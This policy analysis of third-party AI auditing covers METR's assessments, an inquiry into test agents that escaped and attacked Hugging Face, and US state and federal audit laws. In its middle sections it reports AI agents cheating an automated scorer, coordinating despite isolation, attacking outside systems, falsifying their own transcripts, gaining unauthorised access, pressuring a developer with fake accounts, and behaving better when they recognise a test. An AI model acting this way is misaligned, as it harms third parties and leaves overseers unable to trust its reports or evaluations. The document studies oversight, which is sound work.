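The deeper access also made the assessment harder for the public to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could help other developers speed up their work. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

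That is a legitimate reason, and partly a safety one, because competitors who learned from an audit how to automate research could increase the risk being assessed. But readers had to accept METR's conclusions largely on trust. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

Secrecy does not always obstruct auditors this much. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions apart from exceptions noted in the text. The problem seems worst where evidence about risk is also a commercial secret, as evidence about faster AI research usually is. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests publishing a redacted version of the audit report and giving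 the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Regulators could then question the auditor's interpretation even if the public could not.

### The Hugging Face inquiry

In July 2026, several AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI published a 37-page account on 26 August, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis the same day. Platformer pointed out that OpenAI was not required to publish so much detail or to let the outside researchers in.

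In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) answered seven questions about what the agents had done and why. OpenAI decided which dates and questions the inquiry would cover. It did not cover earlier incidents during training, an intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal investigation or its plans to prevent another attack. The investigators did not see OpenAI's account before publication and did not check its claims.

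The three investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. After the first visit, they had questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data. After the second, they pointed out that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI provided a fuller set. They ended up with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. A small part of the relevant activity was still missing.

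They concluded that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many agents had received impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for ways to cheat the automated scorer, which led to the attack. Agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

The agents had tried to alter their own transcripts, and in about 7% of those the investigators evaluated, they had succeeded in places, making it look as if they had run a different command. All the changes the investigators found were small, but transcripts were one of their two main sources of evidence. An auditor who has to doubt both the company's records and the models' transcripts would need an independent way to confirm them.

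Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of its models' time for free. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, added that the inquiry used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. Models from the same family might share blind spots, though this does not mean the analysis was wrong. An auditor could reduce that risk by repeating part of the analysis with another company's model.

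AI use probably cost more than the people. Even at the $1 million a year that Thomas suggests for a good engineer, three people working full-time for the four weeks between the first visit and publication would have cost about $230,000. An audit budget based on salaries alone would be much too small. The $400,000 is an estimate of the credits spent, and OpenAI's own cost of running the models may have been lower. An independent auditor would still have to pay the going rate or ask for the same favour.

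The investigators also wrote that METR relies on good working relationships with companies, and that they did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. These concerns affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, though they stood by their substantive conclusions. A verifier with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about its relationships with developers. OpenAI also limited the investigators to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning.

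After the inquiry, METR called for developers to keep systematic records of incidents and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder reported that METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers had acted against users' intentions, broken out of tests or faked results. METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

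### Faults that ordinary checks could find

Auditors can detect some serious faults with existing methods. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The Next Web, drawing on the August risk report, reported that these filters had not run on 133 million chats with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. A compliance auditor should have been able to find this gap by comparing a sample of chats with the filters' logs, provided the sample included contractor chats. The auditor could have done this without having to judge whether the filters were good enough.

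Preparing for an outside review can also lead a company to find problems it had missed. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. The company found these transcripts in August while collecting material METR had requested, before METR had analysed anything. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

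These cases make compliance audits look worthwhile, but checks on narrow questions can also miss more important problems. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) warns that badly designed assessment could overlook the main ways in which AI causes harm, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. An auditor could similarly confirm that all of Meridian's filters were running without anyone checking whether they worked.

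### Models that notice a test

A model evaluation is useful only if the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. In August, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the models answered more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI company. In Krywko's Scientific American article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said that older models had sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they recognised the user. Newer models don't, which makes the problem harder to spot.

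An example with invented figures shows how much this could matter. Suppose Meridian's model would do something dangerous in one in 100 real tasks of a certain kind, and a verifier runs 1,000 tests. If the model cannot tell the tests from real work, the verifier should expect about ten failures and will almost certainly see at least one. If the model recognises nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly in those, the verifier should expect only one failure and has a 37% chance of seeing none. Running more tests would help unless the model recognised all of them.

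Specialists disagree about how to interpret good results in safety tests. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about why newer models had behaved better. One explanation was better training, and the other was that the newer models knew they were being tested. These explanations would justify opposite conclusions about safety, and the models' behaviour in the tests is not enough to show which is right. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that this kind of awareness may be more common than the company believes.

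Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors should sample what a model does when it does not think anyone is watching. Steinhardt replied that random samples of real use do not reveal new problems before they happen. Auditors probably need both tests, to look for dangers that have not occurred yet, and samples of ordinary use, to check whether a model that behaved well in tests behaves as well outside them. Sampling would require access to customers' conversations or a company's internal work, which raises privacy problems that tests avoid.

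### How safe is safe enough?

METR's October review appeared more than three months after the date of the models it covered. A certificate that took as long to issue would often describe a model the developer had already replaced. Tests also become outdated. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, noted that the company's best task-based tests of automated AI research had saturated, meaning models now do so well on them that the scores reveal little about further progress.

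Even if audits were quicker, auditors would still lack an agreed standard of adequacy. Anthropic sets its own thresholds, and it reported in August that it had updated two of them since its previous report: the thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. There may have been good reasons for both changes, but a developer that can change a threshold has some control over whether it passes an assessment based on it.

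Even a fixed threshold does not guarantee a clear answer. METR, for example, could say only that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed one. That answer is honest and useful to researchers, but it would be much less useful under an IVO scheme with a safe harbour, because a court would need to know whether the developer had passed. Verifiers would be under pressure to turn an uncertain judgement into a pass or a fail, and those that depended on the developer for income would have a reason to pass it.

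Ajeya Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, thinks the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that developers do not yet make standardised safety claims that an outsider could clearly prove or disprove. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or just better at those tests. Cotra also thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead.

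Cotra still sees a role for outside evaluators, and wants the evidence about risk to be public because researchers cannot develop safety standards from private judgements. Anthropic's November redactions show how difficult publishing it will be. The evidence most useful for writing a standard may be what a developer least wants its competitors to see. Developers could compromise by sharing it with several rival assessors under the same confidentiality rules, so that at least the assessors' disagreements would become known.

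### Auditors inside the company

In September, Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic and to give them the right to publish their findings. Anthropic would keep the right to redact sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that a developer that reserves a right to redact has already failed on safety. This goes too far, since an auditor's report could help attackers or competitors. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, objected more persuasively that decisions about redaction would be political and commercial, not technical. A neutral referee could settle disputes over redactions, but Anthropic's promise, as Krywko describes it, does not include one.

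Chiodo also thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents, because a million documents may be no more useful to them than none. The Hugging Face inquiry partly supports this. The investigators had AI agents to sort through the files, yet they mistook one agent's name, which appeared throughout the agents' messages, for a phase of a project. They learned of the mistake on their third visit to OpenAI.

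Working beside employees can make it harder for auditors to criticise them. Chiodo describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, go for drinks with the staff on Fridays and almost become their friends. Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". A limit on how long an auditor can stay with one company, like the three-year limit in Gujarat, would help.

The number of qualified people limits what outside auditors can find out. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because only an expert in that role can check the work. This seems too strict for a compliance audit, and three people reconstructed much of the Hugging Face attack, though they were answering seven questions about a few days in July. An audit of Meridian as a whole would need specialists in training, cyber security, biological risk and corporate governance.

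## What have American states enacted?

Illinois now requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year. California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, provides for recognising IVOs but does not require developers to use them. The bill originally offered protection from lawsuits to developers whose products earned a certificate, but the final law includes neither the protection nor the certificate. Virginia has ordered a study of how to license IVOs.

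### The liability shield

SB 813 began as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patients' records. According to the California Legislature's history of the bill, McNerney replaced the whole text a month later, in March 2025, with a scheme for MROs, the private certifiers that later became IVOs. The state attorney general would designate certifiers for three years at a time. Each applicant had to submit a plan explaining how it would audit AI and deal with dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The attorney general could accept or reject the plan but not change it. Certifiers would also audit their own independence from the AI industry.

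If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, its certificate would be a defence to any claim except one for intentional misconduct. Ball's scheme would also have withdrawn protection for recklessness and gross negligence. The defence also covered companies that merely used a certified product. Staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee gave the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could sue neither the company nor the developer. The staff thought the defence would give companies a reason not to look for dangers, because a company that knew of none could hardly have intended the harm.

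The committee's staff also expected certifiers to lower their standards to win clients, since the worst penalty for a certifier was losing its designation. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become a certifier itself and thought only a handful of organisations would qualify.

Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents lawyers who sue on behalf of injured people, made the best argument against the shield. It argued that a court could already treat a developer's compliance with good standards as evidence of care, so the shield would matter most when a certifier's standards were poor. A coalition of consumer, children's and technology-policy groups added that a developer would keep its protection even while the attorney general was revoking its certifier's designation.

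Business groups also opposed the bill, although it offered their members near-immunity. The California Chamber of Commerce said that the attorney general's office lacked the technical expertise to choose certifiers and that terms such as "heightened care" were too vague. TechNet, a technology trade association, wanted the state to rely on established standards bodies and complained that the certifiers would exclude industry. In California, the shield antagonised consumer groups and did not win over the main trade associations, even though supporters of such shields expect them to persuade developers to accept oversight. The associations do, however, represent many companies besides frontier developers.

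At the end of April 2025, McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that only developers could use. Victims in negligence cases already have to prove carelessness, so this version would probably have given developers little extra protection. The Judiciary Committee approved SB 813 by 10 votes to 0, but the Appropriations Committee held it on 23 May, which stopped it for the year. Some commentators still described it as a failed bill in July 2026, when it was already far along in the Assembly.

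McNerney removed the presumption altogether when he revived the bill on 5 January 2026. His statement in the California Legislature's analysis of the new version did not give a reason. The most likely explanation is that the presumption had become the bill's main weakness. The consumer coalition had asked him to remove it, and the Appropriations Committee's staff had warned that it could make court cases longer and more complex. Removing it did not satisfy the critics at first. Consumer Attorneys and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, still opposed the bill in January. TechNet, which had opposed the bill when it offered immunity as an incentive, now objected that the scheme lacked "clear incentives".

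### A commission, then no commission

The January version gave the attorney general's job to a new California AI Standards and Safety Commission. Its members could not work for AI developers or own shares in them, except through funds, and could not take a job at an IVO for a year after leaving. Each IVO would propose its own definition of acceptable risk and measurable targets for showing that products met it. The commission could end an IVO's designation if a product it had verified caused the kind of harm the IVO was supposed to prevent. The Senate passed this version by 31 votes to 7 on 27 January.

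By June, McNerney had changed the proposal so that a new seven-member commission would set the standards itself, with two seats for businesses that develop or deploy AI. The commission would write minimum standards for checking compliance with state law, and advanced standards for products that substantially exceeded the law's requirements. IVOs would specialise in the advanced standards, which covered whether a product's risks were acceptable for its purpose and whether the measures against them were adequate. This was close to an adequacy assessment in which a public body decided what counted as adequate, as Hadfield and Clark had wanted.

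The bill attracted more supporters in this form. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, they included the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, and the Little Hoover Commission, which advises the state on how to run its government. The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, liked that experts could update the standards without a new law. Encode, another campaign group, offered its support if legislators could appoint some of the commissioners, and McNerney let them appoint two of the seven. The Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough to set standards for health care, finance, transport and every other industry that uses AI. It also asked whether the commission would have to follow the state's normal rule-making procedure, which lets the public comment and courts review the result.

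In August, staff of the Assembly Appropriations Committee estimated that the commission would probably cost tens of millions of dollars to run, more than Congress gave CAISI for 2026. It would have needed outside experts to turn the working groups' advice into standards, and staff to take those standards through formal rule-making. Less than three weeks later, McNerney dropped the commission and gave a smaller job to the Government Operations Agency, an existing department that oversees the state's technology projects. The Assembly passed the bill by 67 votes to 6 on 30 August, and the Senate agreed to the changes by 37 to 0.

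Anthropic, Encode and Fathom supported the final bill. Anthropic argued in its letter to legislators that ordinary AI audits check a company's internal controls, whereas IVOs can also assess the models themselves. The final Senate analysis listed only one opponent, the Business Software Alliance, which thought a state scheme was premature and doubted the bill did enough to ensure that IVOs were competent. According to CIO Dive, OpenAI said it would prefer Congress to require independent assessments but called California's laws a step in the right direction.

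### What California's law does

California's law gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how organisations apply to become IVOs, what criteria they must meet, and how it will suspend or end a designation. At a minimum, the agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system and explain its methods, whether it has enough technical experts, and whether it is independent of the companies it assesses. The law sets no date for designating the first IVO, so California may not have one until 2028.

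The agency must set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so developers will help write the criteria for choosing their own examiners. This is a reasonable way to get technical advice, but it makes the agency's ability to question that advice more important. Yet the law does not require the agency to hire its own AI specialists.

An IVO may charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. The bill's 24 August version defined an IVO as having no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company. A very late amendment, on 26 August, removed "financial" from that test and added the permission to accept fees. Under the earlier wording, a verifier that earned half its income from Meridian might not have qualified. It can now qualify if it manages the conflict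 of interest well enough to satisfy the agency.

Like Apollo's rule, the ban on paying for results still leaves Meridian free to drop an IVO after an unfavourable report. The agency could reduce this problem in its criteria, for instance by limiting how much of an IVO's income may come from one client. Anthropic had gone further in a policy proposal it published in June, suggesting that governments fund evaluators or arrange pooled funding so that evaluators would not depend financially on any one developer.

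The law does not require developers to hire an IVO, so Meridian can decline to hire one if it thinks an IVO would find something embarrassing. An IVO also has no legal right to see a developer's records or models. It will get only the access that the developer agrees to in the contract, as METR and Apollo Research do now.

The public may not learn what an IVO finds. Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report on its standards and methods, including any changes to its funding that affect its independence. The January version would also have required each IVO to report the combined results of its assessments, which companies it had certified and whether those companies had fixed the faults it found, but the enacted law does not. An IVO can redact its report to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe what it has removed and why, and keep the full text for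 five years.

### What an audit is worth in a Californian court

Suppose an agent running on Meridian's model sends a factory machine a wrong instruction, the machine injures a worker, and the worker sues Meridian. Under the March 2025 version of SB 813, Meridian, if certified, would have won the case unless it had meant to cause harm. Under the May 2025 version, the court would instead have presumed that Meridian had taken reasonable care unless there was evidence to the contrary. Under the enacted law, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Meridian can tell the court about its audit, the worker can respond that the auditor was careless or the standard too weak, and the court decides how much weight to give the audit.

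An Assembly committee added this clause in July 2026. It roughly matches what Consumer Attorneys said developers already had, so it is a modest reward for being audited. It also applies to any audit that follows a standard "identified under this chapter", even one not carried out by an IVO, so it gives developers little reason to choose an IVO over a cheaper auditor.

The clause might put more pressure on developers that avoid audits. The Business Software Alliance complained that it could make a voluntary audit something companies were expected to have. A court can't hold Meridian liable just because it failed to meet one of the standards. But if every competitor had an audit, the worker's lawyer could ask why Meridian had not wanted one. This pressure would be much gentler than what Ball proposed, and the injured worker would not lose any rights.

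### California's register of auditors

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Its author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, worked with McNerney on the two bills. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and forbids anyone who is not on it to offer or conduct an AI audit, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that campaigned for both laws. AI auditors must therefore register in order to work, while designation under SB 813 is an extra mark of expertise in assessing risk.

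The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reported an estimated cost of $5 million to $10 million a year for the register under an earlier version of the bill, which would also have let the public report misconduct by auditors. The Transparency Coalition and a local privacy group supported that version and industry associations opposed it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405*.

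The Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade associations told legislators in a letter that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent", with no standard procedures, no rules of professional conduct and too few resources. The staff of the Assembly privacy committee, which Bauer-Kahan chairs, thought this explained why California had repeatedly failed to require AI audits. Legislators had removed audit requirements from several bills, including the one that became the state's 2025 transparency law for frontier developers. An early version of that bill would have required large developers to hire an auditor every year to check whether they were following their own safety protocols.

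Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that California's two laws were a first step towards a system with "more required or expected audits". The laws remove one of the industry's main objections to compulsory audits, because legislators can now point to a register of auditors and, soon, to published criteria. It is less certain that there will be any auditors, because a voluntary scheme guarantees them few clients and the register adds to what they have to do before they can start work.

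### Illinois makes audits compulsory

Illinois instead began by requiring audits. Its legislature passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in May 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker had signed it by early August. It applies to developers of large AI models with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a frontier AI framework and update it every year, much as California already requires. They must also hire an outside auditor every year, which neither California's nor New York's law on frontier models requires. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill.

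The audit's main subject is whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. The California Legislature's account of SB 315 lists what the auditor's report must contain:

- any important departures from the law's requirements, the reasons for them and recommendations for better compliance
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the authority to carry them out
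- the methods the auditor used and the kinds of information it reviewed
- the names of the people who did the work, any conflicts of interest they had and the auditor's procedures for managing them

The lead auditor must sign the report. The state's attorney general and its emergency management agency can read it in full, but the developer only has to publish a high-level summary.

This is a compliance audit, so the auditor does not have to decide whether the developer's framework is strong enough. Each developer writes the framework that its auditor will check, which helps explain the developers' support for the bill.

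Even so, the law requires a developer to let its auditor see all the materials reasonably necessary for the work, a right that METR and the Hugging Face investigators did not have. An auditor with that right should be able to find faults such as the missing filters on Anthropic's contractor chats. The disclosure of conflicts of interest is also useful after the dispute over evaluators' personal ties, although the public may never see the details if the developer leaves them out of its summary.

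The weakest part of SB 315 is that it lets developers choose their own auditors. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but AI auditing has few such standards, as the trade associations told California. Until it has more, a thorough auditor and a superficial one could both claim to have followed the law, and the developer could hire either. California's criteria may eventually help, because an Illinois developer could choose a firm that California has designated as an IVO.

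The fines are also small for companies of this size. Zweifel-Keegan wrote in *A view from DC*, a June 2026 column for the privacy association IAPP, that the state laws on frontier models cap a developer's total liability for incidents at between $1 million and $3 million. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion earns $3 million in about 80 minutes. Ball estimates that its audit could cost up to $20 million a year, so a company that cared only about money might prefer to pay the fine. Large developers will probably comply anyway, because refusing a safety audit they had publicly supported would damage their reputation.

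### Virginia and Connecticut

Virginia enacted HB 797, which requires the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study whether to license verifiers and to recommend a law. A new or existing state agency would issue any licences. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027, a year before California's deadline for its own criteria.

Connecticut's SB 5 creates a pilot programme for up to five approved IVOs. The cap might encourage honest auditing, as Duflo and colleagues' argument about small markets implies, but it would leave developers with fewer specialists to choose from. TechNet cited the pilot and an IVO proposal in Ohio as evidence that developers could soon face incompatible standards in different states.

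That risk is still small, because Illinois is the only one of these states that requires frontier developers to be audited. Congress could also override some of the state laws before they have much effect. The table compares the first version of California's scheme with the laws that California, Illinois and Virginia enacted.

| | Must developers be audited? | Who licenses the auditor | What the auditor judges | Who pays | What a pass earns |
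|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 as of March 2025 | No | The attorney general | Whether the developer took heightened care and followed best practice | The bill set no rule | A defence to claims for injury or property damage, except intentional misconduct |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 as enacted | No | The state registers all auditors, and the Government Operations Agency designates some as IVOs | Internal controls needed to comply with state law; IVOs can also assess risk | The developer may pay market rates, but not for a particular result | Evidence that a court can consider |
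| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes, every year, if revenue is above $500 million | No state licensing body; the developer chooses | Compliance with the law and the developer's own framework, and internal controls | The developer | Evidence of compliance with the law |
| Virginia, HB 797 | No | Undecided; the study will recommend a state agency | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

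## What would the FRONTIER Act require?

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest AI developers to get an adequacy assessment from an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department. No state yet requires an adequacy assessment. Smaller frontier developers would need either a compliance audit like the one in Illinois or no audit. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, with two more sponsors from each party.

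### Three tiers of developer

The bill covers any company that has trained a frontier model or started to train one. The text before the U.S. House of Representatives defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. A company's duties then depend on its revenue and its spending on AI development, both added up over the previous 36 months and including its affiliates:

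- **Every frontier developer** must publish a report on each new model by the time it releases it, covering the model's intended uses and any risk assessments. It must also tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident within 72 hours.
- **A large developer**, with revenue above $50 million and development spending of at least $1 billion, must also publish and follow a frontier AI framework, register with the department and hire an outside auditor every year for a compliance audit. Every three months, it must normally send the department a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of its own models.
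- **A very large developer**, with revenue above $5 billion and development spending of at least $10 billion, must do all this and hire an IVO for an adequacy assessment at least every six months.

Critical safety incidents include the theft of a model and loss of control over one, so the attack on Hugging Face would probably have counted. Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor, announced her support the week OpenAI's models escaped. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), she called the escape "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". But the bill makes incident reports confidential. They would go to the department and to any state attorney general who asked for them, and Congress would receive anonymised summaries once a year.

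Suppose that over the past three years Meridian has earned $30 billion and spent $40 billion on development. It needs both a compliance auditor and an IVO. A smaller rival, Larkfield, has earned $400 million and spent $2 billion, so it needs only the compliance auditor. A third company, Tessera, has spent $12 billion on research and sold nothing.

King, who supports the bill, points out that a company like Tessera would escape the IVO assessment because a developer must meet both the revenue and the spending condition. The middle tier also has a revenue condition, so Tessera would not need a framework or a compliance audit either, although it has spent six times as much as Larkfield. If it used its model only for its own research, it would have nothing to report unless there was an incident. METR considered AI that speeds up a developer's own research a serious enough risk to assess separately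 at Anthropic, but the bill would not require any outside review of Tessera.

King would close the gap by letting either condition put a company in the top tier. That would catch Tessera, but it could also force a carmaker with huge revenue to hire an IVO just because it had trained one frontier model. A test based on spending alone would avoid both problems. It would also suit another sponsor, Scott Franklin, who praised the bill for basing coverage on AI research spending.

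The computing threshold has a similar weakness. The Commerce Department could raise it but not lower it. King notes that better algorithms might let a developer build an equally dangerous model with less computing power, and such a model could fall outside the law. The bill requires officials to consider advances in efficiency when they review the threshold, but those advances would usually be a reason to lower it.

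### From report to response

An IVO would assess only catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a material risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model helping someone make or release a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Thousands of small frauds that together cost billions would probably not count, because no single incident would be large enough.

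The developer would have to give the IVO prompt access to unredacted records, computer systems and staff. The developer could impose only security and confidentiality rules that were narrowly tailored to protect its secrets. The IVO would have to report anything that materially limited its work.

If Meridian's IVO reported on 1 June that the company's monitoring was too weak, Meridian and the government would receive the report at the same time. Meridian would have until 15 June to explain what it would do about the problem. The IVO would then have a week to say whether that was enough. By 1 July, Meridian would have to send the government a summary that included this opinion and publish a redacted copy of the original report.

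If a new ability made the June findings out of date in August, the IVO would have seven days to send a supplementary report. This would reduce the kind of delay that weakened METR's October review. The government could also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after an incident, so an inquiry like the one into the Hugging Face attack would no longer depend on the developer's invitation.

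Meridian would have to respond to the IVO's recommendations, but the bill does not clearly require it to follow them. It could be fined for failing to hire an IVO, refusing access or not responding to a report, but not for inadequate safety practices. The bill requires officials to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action". A court might read this as covering developers, but the phrase appears in a list of rules for IVOs, so it may cover only them. Unless the danger was imminent, Meridian could reply that it disagreed and continue as before.

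A developer could therefore pay up to $1 million a day for breaking its own framework, but nothing for having a weak one that met the government's minimum requirements. Fathom supports the bill but wants Congress to change this by giving the government more ways to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

Ignoring an IVO would carry other risks. Customers could read the public version of its report, and the bill gives developers no safe harbour. If Meridian dismissed a warning about its monitoring and someone was later hurt, the victim's lawyer could use the warning as evidence of carelessness.

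### Licensing the verifiers

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license IVOs. Each applicant would submit a plan describing its tests, the qualifications of its staff, and how it would get faults corrected and keep up with new technology. Before granting a license, the Under Secretary would have to find every part of the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. Panels of experts could advise on particular risks, much as Hadfield and Clark suggested.

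The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence after finding that its methods had become obsolete, that it had lost its independence, or that models it had verified lacked adequate protection. In the last case, the IVO could defend itself by showing that it had reported the fault and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer then failed to carry out. This defence would give IVOs a good reason to report faults in writing.

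Revocation would also harm innocent developers less than it would under Ball's 2025 scheme, because they would have no liability shield to lose. They would still have to find a new IVO.

The bill is stricter about conflicts of interest for compliance auditors than for IVOs. A compliance auditor and its client could not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the audit's result. For IVOs, the bill leaves nearly all the detail to the Under Secretary, who would have to write rules on conflicts of interest and on reporting their funding sources. The bill itself does not ban IVO fees that depend on the result, though the Under Secretary presumably would.

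Each developer would choose its own IVO. The bill neither requires IVOs to rotate nor limits how much of their income can come from one client, although few companies would be large enough to need an IVO. The Under Secretary could add such limits in the rules, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the independence of IVOs.

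The bill would protect a licensed IVO from lawsuits by victims of a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. Plaintiffs would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases.

This immunity goes too far. Some protection is reasonable, because one lawsuit over a catastrophe could bankrupt a small firm, and few firms would apply for a licence if they faced that risk. But if an IVO deliberately concealed a fault in Meridian's model, and hackers used the model to do $5 billion of damage without injuring anyone, the victims could sue Meridian but not the IVO. The bill forbids IVOs to lie in their reports but sets no fine for it. Other laws on false statements might apply, but under the bill a dishonest IVO would mainly risk its licence and reputation.

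### Fines and emergency orders

Developers would face much larger fines than in Illinois, up to $1 million for each day of a violation. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in about $55 million a day, so the maximum fine for one violation would be slightly less than 2% of its daily revenue. The US Attorney General could sue to collect the fines, and so could any state attorney general who had opted in to receive reports.

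The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This power would cover Tessera, although the government would know much less about its models than about Meridian's. An IVO that discovered such a risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

The Secretary could start with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The developer would first get a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. It could then ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to justify the order and decide the case within 30 days. A final order would need written findings and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with new findings. Violating either kind of order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully could lead to up to ten years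 in prison.

These rules would have given Anthropic more protection when the department restricted Claude Fable 5 in June. The department would have had to describe the danger, state the conditions for lifting the order and send Congress a copy within three days. But a court might not have helped in time, because the restrictions lasted 18 days and courts could not normally review a provisional order until a final one had replaced it.

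The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could try to avoid this rule by justifying a restriction on other grounds, such as ordinary export control, which the government used against Fable 5.

The bill's requirement for technical evidence is also weak. Before making a final finding, the Secretary must prepare a technical assessment using any relevant methods the department has published. If the department has published none, the Secretary does not have to prepare the assessment. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but can ignore the advice.

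### Overriding state audit laws

The FRONTIER Act would pre-empt (displace) state laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting, as far as they concern catastrophic risk. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and apply general laws such as tort law.

The bill would override existing state laws too, although King describes it as overriding new ones. It would forbid states to "adopt or enforce" such laws, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names three existing ones as targets: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The sponsors therefore seem to want to displace Illinois's compulsory audits. California's SB 813 has a better chance of surviving because it doesn't oblige developers to do anything. The state's register of auditors probably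 does too, since it regulates auditors rather than developers.

Obernolte's office says a uniform national standard would avoid a patchwork of state rules, but the bill's pre-emption clause would take effect before federal audits began. The bill does not delay that clause, so Illinois could lose the power to enforce its audits as soon as the president signed. Federal compliance audits would start a year later, and IVO assessments later still. Congress could avoid the gap by leaving each state law in force until the federal duty that replaces it begins.

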